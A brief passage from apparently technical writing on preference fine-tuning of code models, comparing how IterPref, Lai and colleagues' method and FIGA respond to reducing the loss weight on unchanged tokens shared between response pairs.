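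In the experiments on response pairs, by contrast, the *IterPref* model stopped writing usable code when trained without the unchanged lines, and Lai and colleagues' scores fell as the weight on shared tokens approached 0. The results may differ because FIGA's first term directly raises the probability of the revised wording, while a pairwise loss may need a positive net weight on the unchanged text to do so.
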